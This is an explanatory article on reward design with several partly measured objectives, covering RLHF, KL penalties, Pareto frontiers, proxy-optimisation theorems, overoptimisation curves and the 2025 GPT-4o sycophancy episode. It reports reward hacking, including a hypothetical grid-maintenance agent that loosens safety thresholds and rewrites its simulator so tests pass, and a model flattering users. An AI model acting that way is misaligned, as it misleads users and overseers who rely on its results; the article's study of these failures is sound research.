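# Compromise among several partly measured objectives in reward design

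## Several objectives, incomplete measurements and unknown limits

Reward design means deciding what training will push an AI system towards. Training works by raising a number called the reward, and the designer writes the rule that produces it. The rule is easy to write for a chess program, which can get one point for a win, but harder for a chat assistant, because the designer wants several things at once. The assistant's answers should help the user and do no harm. They should also be short, since every extra word takes computing time, and candid, with no flattery or hidden doubts. Each of these is an *objective*, one respect in which the designer wants the system to do well.

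The simplest approach is to choose one measurable quantity, train the system to maximize it, and hope that the other objectives are met too. A designer needs a reason to choose a compromise over this baseline, because a compromise requires measuring several things, deciding how to weigh them against each other, and finding out which combinations the system can reach.

### Training a language model on a reward

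A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. These probabilities make up the model's *policy*, the system's rule for choosing responses or actions, and training adjusts them. The usual way to train a policy on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the early recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and tune it on about 10,000 examples of good answers. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one people prefer. They use these comparisons, which covered 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses on either one objective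 or overall preference.

In each round of the training loop that follows, the current policy samples a response to a prompt, and the reward model gives the whole response a single score. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The revised policy responds to the next prompts. The loop uses only the score to judge responses, without referring to what the designer had in mind.

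The score is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what the designer wants. Raising the proxy tends to improve what the designer wants at first and then to worsen it. Continuing past that point is called *overoptimisation*. Lambert describes a 2022 test in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. In bad cases of overoptimisation, the model repeats itself, switches language midway, or produces readable mathematics with wildly wrong answers. Lambert regards some overoptimisation as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward model is learned and imperfect.

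The common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before the loop began. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy's probability ÷ reference's probability) over responses that the policy itself produces. Take a response to which the reference model gives probability 0.02 and the new policy 0.20. The ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 that response contributes a charge of 0.23 against whatever reward it earns. The charge grows steep when the new policy favours responses that the reference model would almost never give, and these are often the places where a reward model has seen little data and makes its worst mistakes.

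β controls how much the reward can change the policy. For any two responses, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between them by exp(difference in reward ÷ β). If one response scores 0.6 higher than the other, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7 with β = 0.6 and about 20 with β = 0.2. Most RLHF systems still used a penalty of this kind in 2026, according to Lambert. However, the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, regardless of whether the move was for the better.

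### Conflict, measurement and limits

This kind of problem combines several objectives, incomplete measurements and unknown limits. It helps to treat these three difficulties separately, since a designer can face any one of them without the other two.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best policy for one reward function can be far from the best for another, so in general no single policy maximises them all. In language models, the standard example is the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a model that fully answers every question will also explain how to make poison. *EvoPref* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that produced many differently tuned versions of a language model, across which helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at −0.67. The search deliberately keeps solutions with different trade-offs, so this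 figure may well overstate the conflict among models at large. Honesty, as scored by a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, correlated only weakly with helpfulness (−0.31) and harmlessness (0.18). These weak correlations give little reason to expect that rewarding some objectives will also improve one left out of the reward.

A program can count tokens exactly, but designers can measure helpfulness and harmlessness only through raters and reward models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, note that the preference data for such objectives are often noisy or come from separate collections. Other objectives are *unmeasured*, meaning that the training reward does not depend on them. Theorems partly settle whether training on the rest will make them worse. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective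 Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but block a beautiful view. A planner could estimate the value of the lost beauty from nearby house prices, but these are another proxy and leave out everyone who enjoyed the view without owning a house.

This kind of problem has already affected candour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model, and the new version was extremely flattering. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert attributes this behaviour to preference data, which can give too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to being accurate.

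Finally, nobody knows the limits in advance. A policy's *reward vector* lists its average score on each objective. The *achievable set* consists of all reward vectors that some policy available to the training process can reach. The outer edge of this set is the *Pareto frontier*, which consists of the achievable reward vectors that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. (*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) also calls a vector "achievable" if some policy matches or beats it on every entry, which gives the same frontier.) A designer who knew the frontier could pick the preferred point on it, but finding each point can require a training run. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) observe in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that some methods train a separate model for every weighting of the objectives.

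Without the map, designers guess at a reward, train, look at the behaviour, then adjust the reward and retrain until the result seems acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this a "semi-blind manual process". They warn that doubling the reward for power output in a power plant may not double the output. An acceptable result may also be far from the best one. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage quickly and with little loss of torque. The first trained a controller on one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the same two aims and found better controllers.

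The frontier depends on the training process as well as the task. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) starts from the familiar observation that pushing hard on helpfulness often reduces harmlessness. Its remedy was to rewrite training prompts so that each called for several qualities at once. With this change, overall reward rose by 4.6 per cent on average in simultaneous training on several preferences. Some of the apparent conflict between objectives may therefore come from the training data.

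### Three policies for one assistant

Suppose a designer has trained three versions of a chat assistant. The numbers are invented. Helpfulness, harmlessness and candour are scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For tokens, lower is better. The designer can measure the first three columns but has no test for the fourth.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Tokens per answer | Candour (unmeasured) |
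|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 800 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 600 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 400 | 0.50 |

A designer who maximises helpfulness alone will choose A. The designer can see that A is the least harmless of the three policies and uses the most tokens, but no measurement will reveal that it is also the least candid. Using a different proxy changes the choice without solving the problem. Maximising harmlessness alone leads to C, as does minimising token count alone. No single measured objective leads to B, the most candid policy.

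A designer can state a compromise in several ways. *Scalarisation* is any rule that turns several scores into one number to maximise, such as a weighted sum. A *constraint threshold* is the minimum score or maximum cost that a policy must meet. For example, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) trains language models to maximise a primary objective while keeping the secondary ones above adjustable thresholds. A harmlessness threshold of 0.50 would rule out policy A. A *target set* is the set of reward vectors that the designer would accept, such as those with at least 0.50 on both helpfulness and harmlessness and at most 650 tokens per answer. Of the three policies, only B falls inside this set.

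Some researchers doubt that anything beyond a single number is necessary. Roijers and colleagues quote Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. If that is right, a suitable scalarisation, or rule for combining the objectives into one number, always exists in principle. Roijers and colleagues reply, mostly on practical grounds, that writing this rule before training requires people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which they find much harder than choosing among actual alternatives.

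### Mixing policies

The designer has more than three reward vectors to choose from. Suppose that the operator tosses a fair coin before each conversation and runs A on heads and C on tails. Average helpfulness is then (0.90 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.60, and average harmlessness is (0.30 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.60. Answers average 600 tokens. None of the three policies has this reward vector, so mixing has enlarged the achievable set. (Mixing here means choosing between two finished policies at random. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks is a different operation and can give quite different scores.)

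The mixture has the same harmlessness and cost as B, and it is 0.05 more helpful. B is therefore no longer on the Pareto frontier for the measured objectives, and any scalarisation that rises with each measured score will rank the mixture above it. A designer who relies on the measurements will discard B. But the mixture's candour is only 0.35, half of B's 0.70. Every mixture that runs A between about 42 and 50 per cent of the time does at least as well as B on all three measured objectives, but the most candid of these reaches only 0.375. When candour is included, B stays on the frontier, because no mixture of A and C has a candour score above 0.50.

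Roijers and colleagues give a simpler example, adapted from White (1982). Three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. If a policy must always take the same action, all three choices are Pareto optimal. Randomising evenly between the first two gives an average reward of (1.5, 1.5), which is better than the third action on both objectives.

The general result behind these cases concerns deterministic policies, which always respond in the same way to the same situation. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the achievable set is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' reward vectors, meaning all their weighted averages. The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and objectives that differ only in how they score the same course of events. It works because an expected score is a weighted sum of how often each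 action occurs in each situation, so blending the frequencies of two policies blends every score in the same proportion. If the designer has only A, B and C, the achievable set is the filled triangle with those corners. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same geometry. Under a welfare measure that favours balanced scores, mixtures can reach fairer results than any single deterministic policy.

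Whether a mixture is acceptable depends on whether the designer cares about averages. Under the coin toss, half of the conversations run on A, which has a harmlessness of 0.30, and the users in that half gain nothing from C's caution in the other. Hayes and colleagues therefore distinguish cases in which people benefit from the average over many runs from cases in which each person lives with a single outcome. They remark that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. B partly shares this problem, because its 0.60 is also an average over many answers, some of which may be much worse than others.

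Tossing a coin is also a crude way to combine two policies. A policy that responded like C to dangerous prompts and like A to the rest might score higher than the coin toss on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and its reward vector would then lie outside the triangle. The designer cannot tell from the scores of A, B and C whether training could produce such a policy.

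## What happens to objectives left out of the reward

A designer with no test for candour cannot reward it, and may hope that training on the other objectives will leave candour roughly unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a simple mathematical model to work out when this hope is mistaken.

### A model with a shared budget

In the model, a state s of the world consists of L numbers called attributes. The designer values each attribute, so the designer's utility U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay fixed. Resources are limited, which the model represents with a cost function C that also rises with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute also has a lower bound, its worst possible value.

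The designer gives the system a reward that depends on only J of the L attributes. These J attributes correspond to the measured objectives and the other L − J to the unmeasured ones. The system then changes the world step by step, staying within the feasible states, and eventually reaches the highest reward those states allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing more about the steps it takes.

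They prove (Theorem 1) that if the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Suppose the system has settled in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its bound. Every attribute uses part of the budget, so lowering that attribute a little would free enough to slightly increase one of the rewarded attributes. The new state would be feasible. Its reward would be higher, because a rewarded attribute went up and the reward does not depend on the attribute that went down. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible reward, so the system cannot have settled there.

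The theorem assumes only that the omitted attribute uses resources that could go elsewhere, not that it conflicts directly with the reward. The whole proof depends on that assumption, which can fail. Suppose the three chat assistants A, B and C, and mixtures of them, are the only policies that training can reach. Maximising helpfulness leads to A, the least candid policy, as the theorem predicts. But maximising harmlessness leads to C, whose candour is well above the minimum, because no policy in the set gives up candour to become more harmless than C. Before applying the theorem to a real system, a designer has to ask whether sacrificing the unmeasured objective would increase the reward.

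### The recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Users have finite attention and the screen has finite space, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

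Suppose the service starts with low revenue and engagement (2 each) and high diversity and well-being (6.78 each), which uses the whole budget. The system then raises the two rewarded attributes together and makes room in the budget by lowering the other two together. No attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
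| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 4.00 | 5.83 | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete reward raises utility for the first half of the path, up to 20, the highest value any feasible state can give. Utility then falls, and by the fifth row the service is back at its original utility. As reward rises by its last 0.6 points, utility falls by 3.4 points.

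The turn comes because each added unit of revenue takes away more diversity as revenue grows. At the start, diversity falls by about 0.3 units per unit of revenue gained. When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, the rate is about 7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this with an attribute's *sensitivity*, the extra utility per unit of budget given to it. Here the sensitivity is 1 ÷ (2 × the attribute's value), so budget adds the most utility where an attribute is low. Moving budget from diversity to revenue raises utility until the two are equal, but the reward gives the system no reason to stop there.

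### How bad it can get

Theorem 1 establishes where the omitted attributes end up, but not that this is bad for the designer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the final state may even be optimal. Their Theorem 2 addresses harm. It assumes that for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Under this condition, for any incomplete reward, any omitted attribute and any u, however low, there is some number B such that if the omitted attribute can fall below B, maximising the reward eventually takes utility down to u or lower. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this to hold for every such choice.

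A set of points is compact if it contains its boundary and does not extend to infinity. In the model this means, loosely, that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the available resources or is undesirable. The condition does not include the lower bounds, which enter the theorem separately through B.

The main step of the proof resembles the earlier one. A state is acceptable if it is feasible and its utility is at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of the acceptable states has the highest reward among them. If the lower bound permits it, lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state to raise a rewarded one earns more reward than any acceptable state can. A system that keeps raising its reward must then leave the acceptable states, whichever optimisation algorithm it uses.

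Compactness tends to hold when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two technical conditions, it holds if every attribute's sensitivity declines towards zero as the attribute grows.

The paper presents the recommendation example as a case of Theorem 2, but it fits only in part. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, since −3 uses as much of the budget as +3. Pushing diversity below zero would therefore use resources instead of freeing them. However low the designer sets the bounds, the reward is highest at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), and utility falls no further than 14.1. The example shows utility rising and then falling below its starting point, but not falling without limit.

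### Neth's objections

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the mathematics and doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. If nobody can measure beauty, the proxy is x alone, and maximising it leads to about (4.25, 0), where utility is 4.25. A world that began at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, is now worse. One that began at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, is slightly better, even though the optimiser reduced its beauty to zero.

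The example satisfies compactness, so Theorem 2 applies, yet from (2, 2) the proxy does no harm. The theorem predicts harm only if the omitted attribute is "able to fall below B", and beauty stops at zero, which is not low enough. If beauty could fall to −1, the optimiser would finish with a utility of about 3.3, so the proxy would then do harm from (2, 2). If it could fall to −10, the final utility would be about −5.7. Theorem 2 therefore shows what would happen if omitted attributes could get bad enough, but not whether they can.

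Neth also objects that compactness excludes reasonable utility functions, namely all those with a floor, such as a designer's score for overall quality from 0 to 1. If utility can never go below zero, every state has a utility of at least zero, so the set that has to be compact is the set of all affordable states, which extends downwards without limit. This has little to do with proxies. Replacing x + y in the example with 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x + y)) keeps utility between 0 and 1 and ranks all states exactly as before. The proxy still leads to the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3), but compactness now fails, so Theorem 2 no longer guarantees anything.

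### Two conditions about balance

In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions that build on Theorem 1. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound in every feasible state that maximises true utility. Maximising the proxy pushes all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it can never reach the best feasible state. Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over fixed resources, where a good settlement would leave at least one of the unrepresented parties with something.

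Missing the best state may be no great loss if the outcome is still better than the start. *Actual Balance* is a stronger condition that compares outcomes with the starting state. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its bound and every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the start. Given Theorem 1, maximising the proxy must then lead to a state worse than the start. In the happiness example, Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), since no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

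The recommendation service narrowly passes the test. It started with a utility of 17.6, and the highest utility possible with well-being at zero is 17.3, reached by setting the other three attributes to 5.77 each. Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. If the service had started at (1, 1, 7, 7), its utility would have been 16, and it would have failed the condition because 16 is below 17.3. Maximising the reward would still have reduced utility to 14.1, because it drives both well-being and diversity to zero.

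Both conditions restrict the utility function less than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so compressing utility into a bounded range affects neither. However, they don't establish that harm is unlimited. Like Theorem 1, they also describe where optimisation ends but not how soon utility starts to fall. Neth acknowledges this limitation and adds that the model covers only proxies that leave features out. A proxy could instead include every feature but weight them wrongly.

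Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss to measure the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible utility minus the utility where the proxy is highest. *Actual proxy loss* is the utility at the start minus the utility where the proxy is highest. In his example, the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, starting from (2, 2).

Ideal loss is the most that better measurement can be worth. Finding out and maximising true utility is better than maximising the proxy if it costs less than 2.4, but it may not be better than doing nothing. From (3, 3), perfect measurement could raise utility only from 6 to 6.64. If it cost 1, measuring everything would be better than maximising x, but doing nothing would be better still.

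### Catastrophe with bounded utility

Severe harm is possible even when utility has a lower bound. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) keep true reward between −1 and 1 and ask how much a designer must communicate to make a fixed objective safe. They consider a highly capable agent whose objective depends only on outcomes. In their hypothetical example, the agent maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both moves after seeing them, but there are too many possible moves to list in advance.

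Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. The second factor is needed because naming one safe outcome is useless if the agent cannot attain it, so the objective must in effect contain a long list of alternatives.

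How alarming this result is depends on the formula's inputs. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, each is attainable with a probability of one in a million, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach their far larger figures by treating an outcome as a whole history of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one safe history might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of such histories. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, or, in an extended version, nothing about outcomes outside its group. People's preferences are surely more regular than this, so the theorem is stronger evidence that the problem can be severe than that it must be.

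Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, no matter how few bits the designer communicates, some proxy does better than no optimisation if the agent pursues it only weakly.

### Pay for measured work

Economists found the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied a worker who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Earlier theory treated incentive pay as a compromise between motivating workers and protecting them from risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that this theory could not explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage.

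Their answer depends on how tasks compete for effort. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works a full day and divides it as the school asks between exam preparation and encouraging curiosity. The school then adds a bonus for exam results. Each hour the teacher moves to exam preparation now brings in more money and is no more tiring than the hour it replaces. If the tasks are perfect substitutes in this sense, even a small bonus draws all the effort to the measured one. If the school cannot do without the unmeasured task, it does best to offer no bonus, even though exam results are easy to measure and the teacher would respond strongly to the money.

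The reasoning matches the proof of Theorem 1, with the teacher's effort as the shared budget. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker does a useful amount of unmeasured work without a bonus, so the employer can choose weak incentives or none. That option doesn't exist for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser, because halving its reward leaves the same state with the highest reward. Language-model training lies between the two cases. Under a KL penalty, a weak reward barely changes the policy, which keeps most of the reference model's behaviour, including any candour.

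### Curves of overoptimisation

The theorems describe where optimisation ends, and experiments have traced what happens along the way. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 family. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so the researchers treated the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. Then they optimised against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

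They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

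The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The α term represents the early gain, and the β term represents the growing loss. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

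Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

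Random error in the proxy cannot easily account for the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for luck. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score still comes with half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score never declines. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise takes some other form or something else causes the fall. Sacrificing qualities that the proxy doesn't measure would produce such a decline, although their experiment was not designed to identify the cause.

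Not every flawed proxy follows this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates the value of every response by the same amount. The proxy is inaccurate, but it ranks responses perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. The review also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which true reward improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers.

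*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains how the amount of preference data affects the gain from optimisation, which Gao and colleagues could not determine. In its model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. The logarithm appears because optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution improves only as √log n. M comparisons can give information about at most 2M responses, so they limit how many draws the proxy can tell apart. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation.

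Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score and log M for 99.0 per cent, so the data do not distinguish the two. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better. Either way, returns diminish severely. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. They selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

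Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did train policies and found a similar rise and fall. Their reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, which a cheap language model checked off. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, about 20 times as expensive, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of difficult medical questions. The cheap model's score for these answers rose to 72 per cent. The stronger model's score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, so the policy was worse after 360 more steps of training. On science questions, the stronger model's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak.

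The stronger judge is also only a proxy. If it were always too strict by the same amount, its whole curve would be lower, but this would not make the curve turn down while the other one rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes. However, they also found that late-stage answers became uniform and template-like, which suggests that the decline was real.

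### Judging error and omission

A falling score can mean that the judge misapplied the criteria or that the criteria left something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that separate these causes, using a panel of three leading models as referees. A stronger training judge greatly reduced the first problem, in which the policy gets credit for criteria it has not met, but did not eliminate the second. When the rubric omitted important ways an answer could go wrong, judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the model from before training. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the judges without a rubric preferred the earlier model on 78.4 per cent of prompts, even when training had used the strong judge.

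This is close to a direct test of what Neth's Actual Balance predicts. Better measurement of the listed criteria did not protect the unlisted ones, and overall quality, as judged without the list, ended below its starting point. However, *Checking the Checkers* also reports an experiment in which incomplete rubrics did only gradual damage, whereas rubrics with reversed criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9. The harm from leaving out a criterion depends largely on whether the policy can gain reward by neglecting it.

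### Flattery in GPT-4o

The most prominent case outside the laboratory is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. In a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

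OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift.

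If this diagnosis is right, the episode differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in that, before the update, a reward that did not target candour gave it some protection. The engineers kept that reward but added another, which made the old one count for less. An unmeasured objective can thus depend on the weight of a measured one without anyone having planned it. However, OpenAI offered the diagnosis only as an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the new signal, so how much the thumbs data contributed remains unknown.

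OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had told the expert testers to look for flattery, though some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The new version did well on the standard evaluations, and a small group of users liked it in a trial. OpenAI released it on the basis of these results and later called this the wrong decision.

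The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared. In such trials OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward signal had just trained the model to earn better ratings of this kind, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in the trial.

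## Measuring each objective separately

A thumbs-up in ChatGPT records that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was accurate, safe or merely flattering. A designer who wants to reward several objectives needs a score for each, but can usually measure them only partly. A score may exist for only some prompts, since a program can check a sum but not a letter of condolence. It may be noisy, as when two raters disagree about the same answer. Or it may measure a stand-in for the objective, such as token count for the cost of running the system. Many scores have more than one of these faults.

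### Two questions about the same pair

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) shows why raters struggle to name the better response with the example of a user who asks a chat assistant how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete and well-organised answer. The second is more helpful and the first less harmful, so a rater who must choose one has to decide how much each quality matters. Another rater may decide differently, and the label doesn't record how either of them weighed the two.

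Their raters therefore worked in two stages. They first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, independently for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

When Dai and colleagues asked raters about helpfulness and safety separately, the raters agreed with each other 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. When they asked for one overall preference instead, agreement was 61.65 per cent. The gain is modest, and so are all three rates, since two raters choosing at random between two options would agree half of the time. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90 per cent of the separate labels but less than 80 per cent of the overall ones.

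Separate questions can also go to different people. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEMUR* that anyone can see whether a robot has grasped an object, but only an expert can judge how stable the grip is or how the parts will wear. Their method trains one reward model for each teacher, using only that teacher's comparisons. On simulated control tasks, it outperformed the existing methods they tested.

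Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep a single question but allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The last answer would mark the serial-killer pair as a conflict, whereas such pairs are commonly discarded. Answering a single question takes raters less work than giving separate rankings, but an "incomparable" label does not show which response is better on which objective. Fitting scores to these labels is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their basic requirements makes the fitting problem convex, so fitting can get stuck on a poor solution.

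### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response y has a score r(y), and that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r(y₁)) ÷ [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))]

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the model. Dai and colleagues trained a separate model this way on each of their two sets of rankings. They call the second a cost model because a higher score means more harm.

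In the formula, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Responses with scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do responses with scores of 102 and 101. No number of comparisons can distinguish these cases, so the scores have no natural zero, and an arbitrary constant can be added to all of them. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A designer can still compare two policies by their average scores on the same prompts, because the constants cancel. But a minimum harmlessness of 0.50, the threshold that ruled out policy A, would be meaningless if the scores came from comparisons alone.

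The unit is a subtler problem. Doubling the gap between two scores from 1 to 2 raises the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer from 0.73 to 0.88, so the data do determine the size of the gap, but only from how consistently raters choose. A gap of one point always means odds of about 2.7 to 1, whatever is at stake. If 95 per cent of raters prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, the gap is 2.9 points. If only 60 per cent prefer the answer that doesn't recommend a dangerous dose, because the others miss the danger, the gap is 0.4. A designer therefore cannot learn from comparisons how many points of helpfulness would make up for one point of harm, and has to choose an exchange rate to add the two scores.

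Even the size of the gap depends on an assumption about the raters' errors. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that normally distributed errors give a different curve. With the standard normal curve, a preference rate of 73 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.61 rather than 1.

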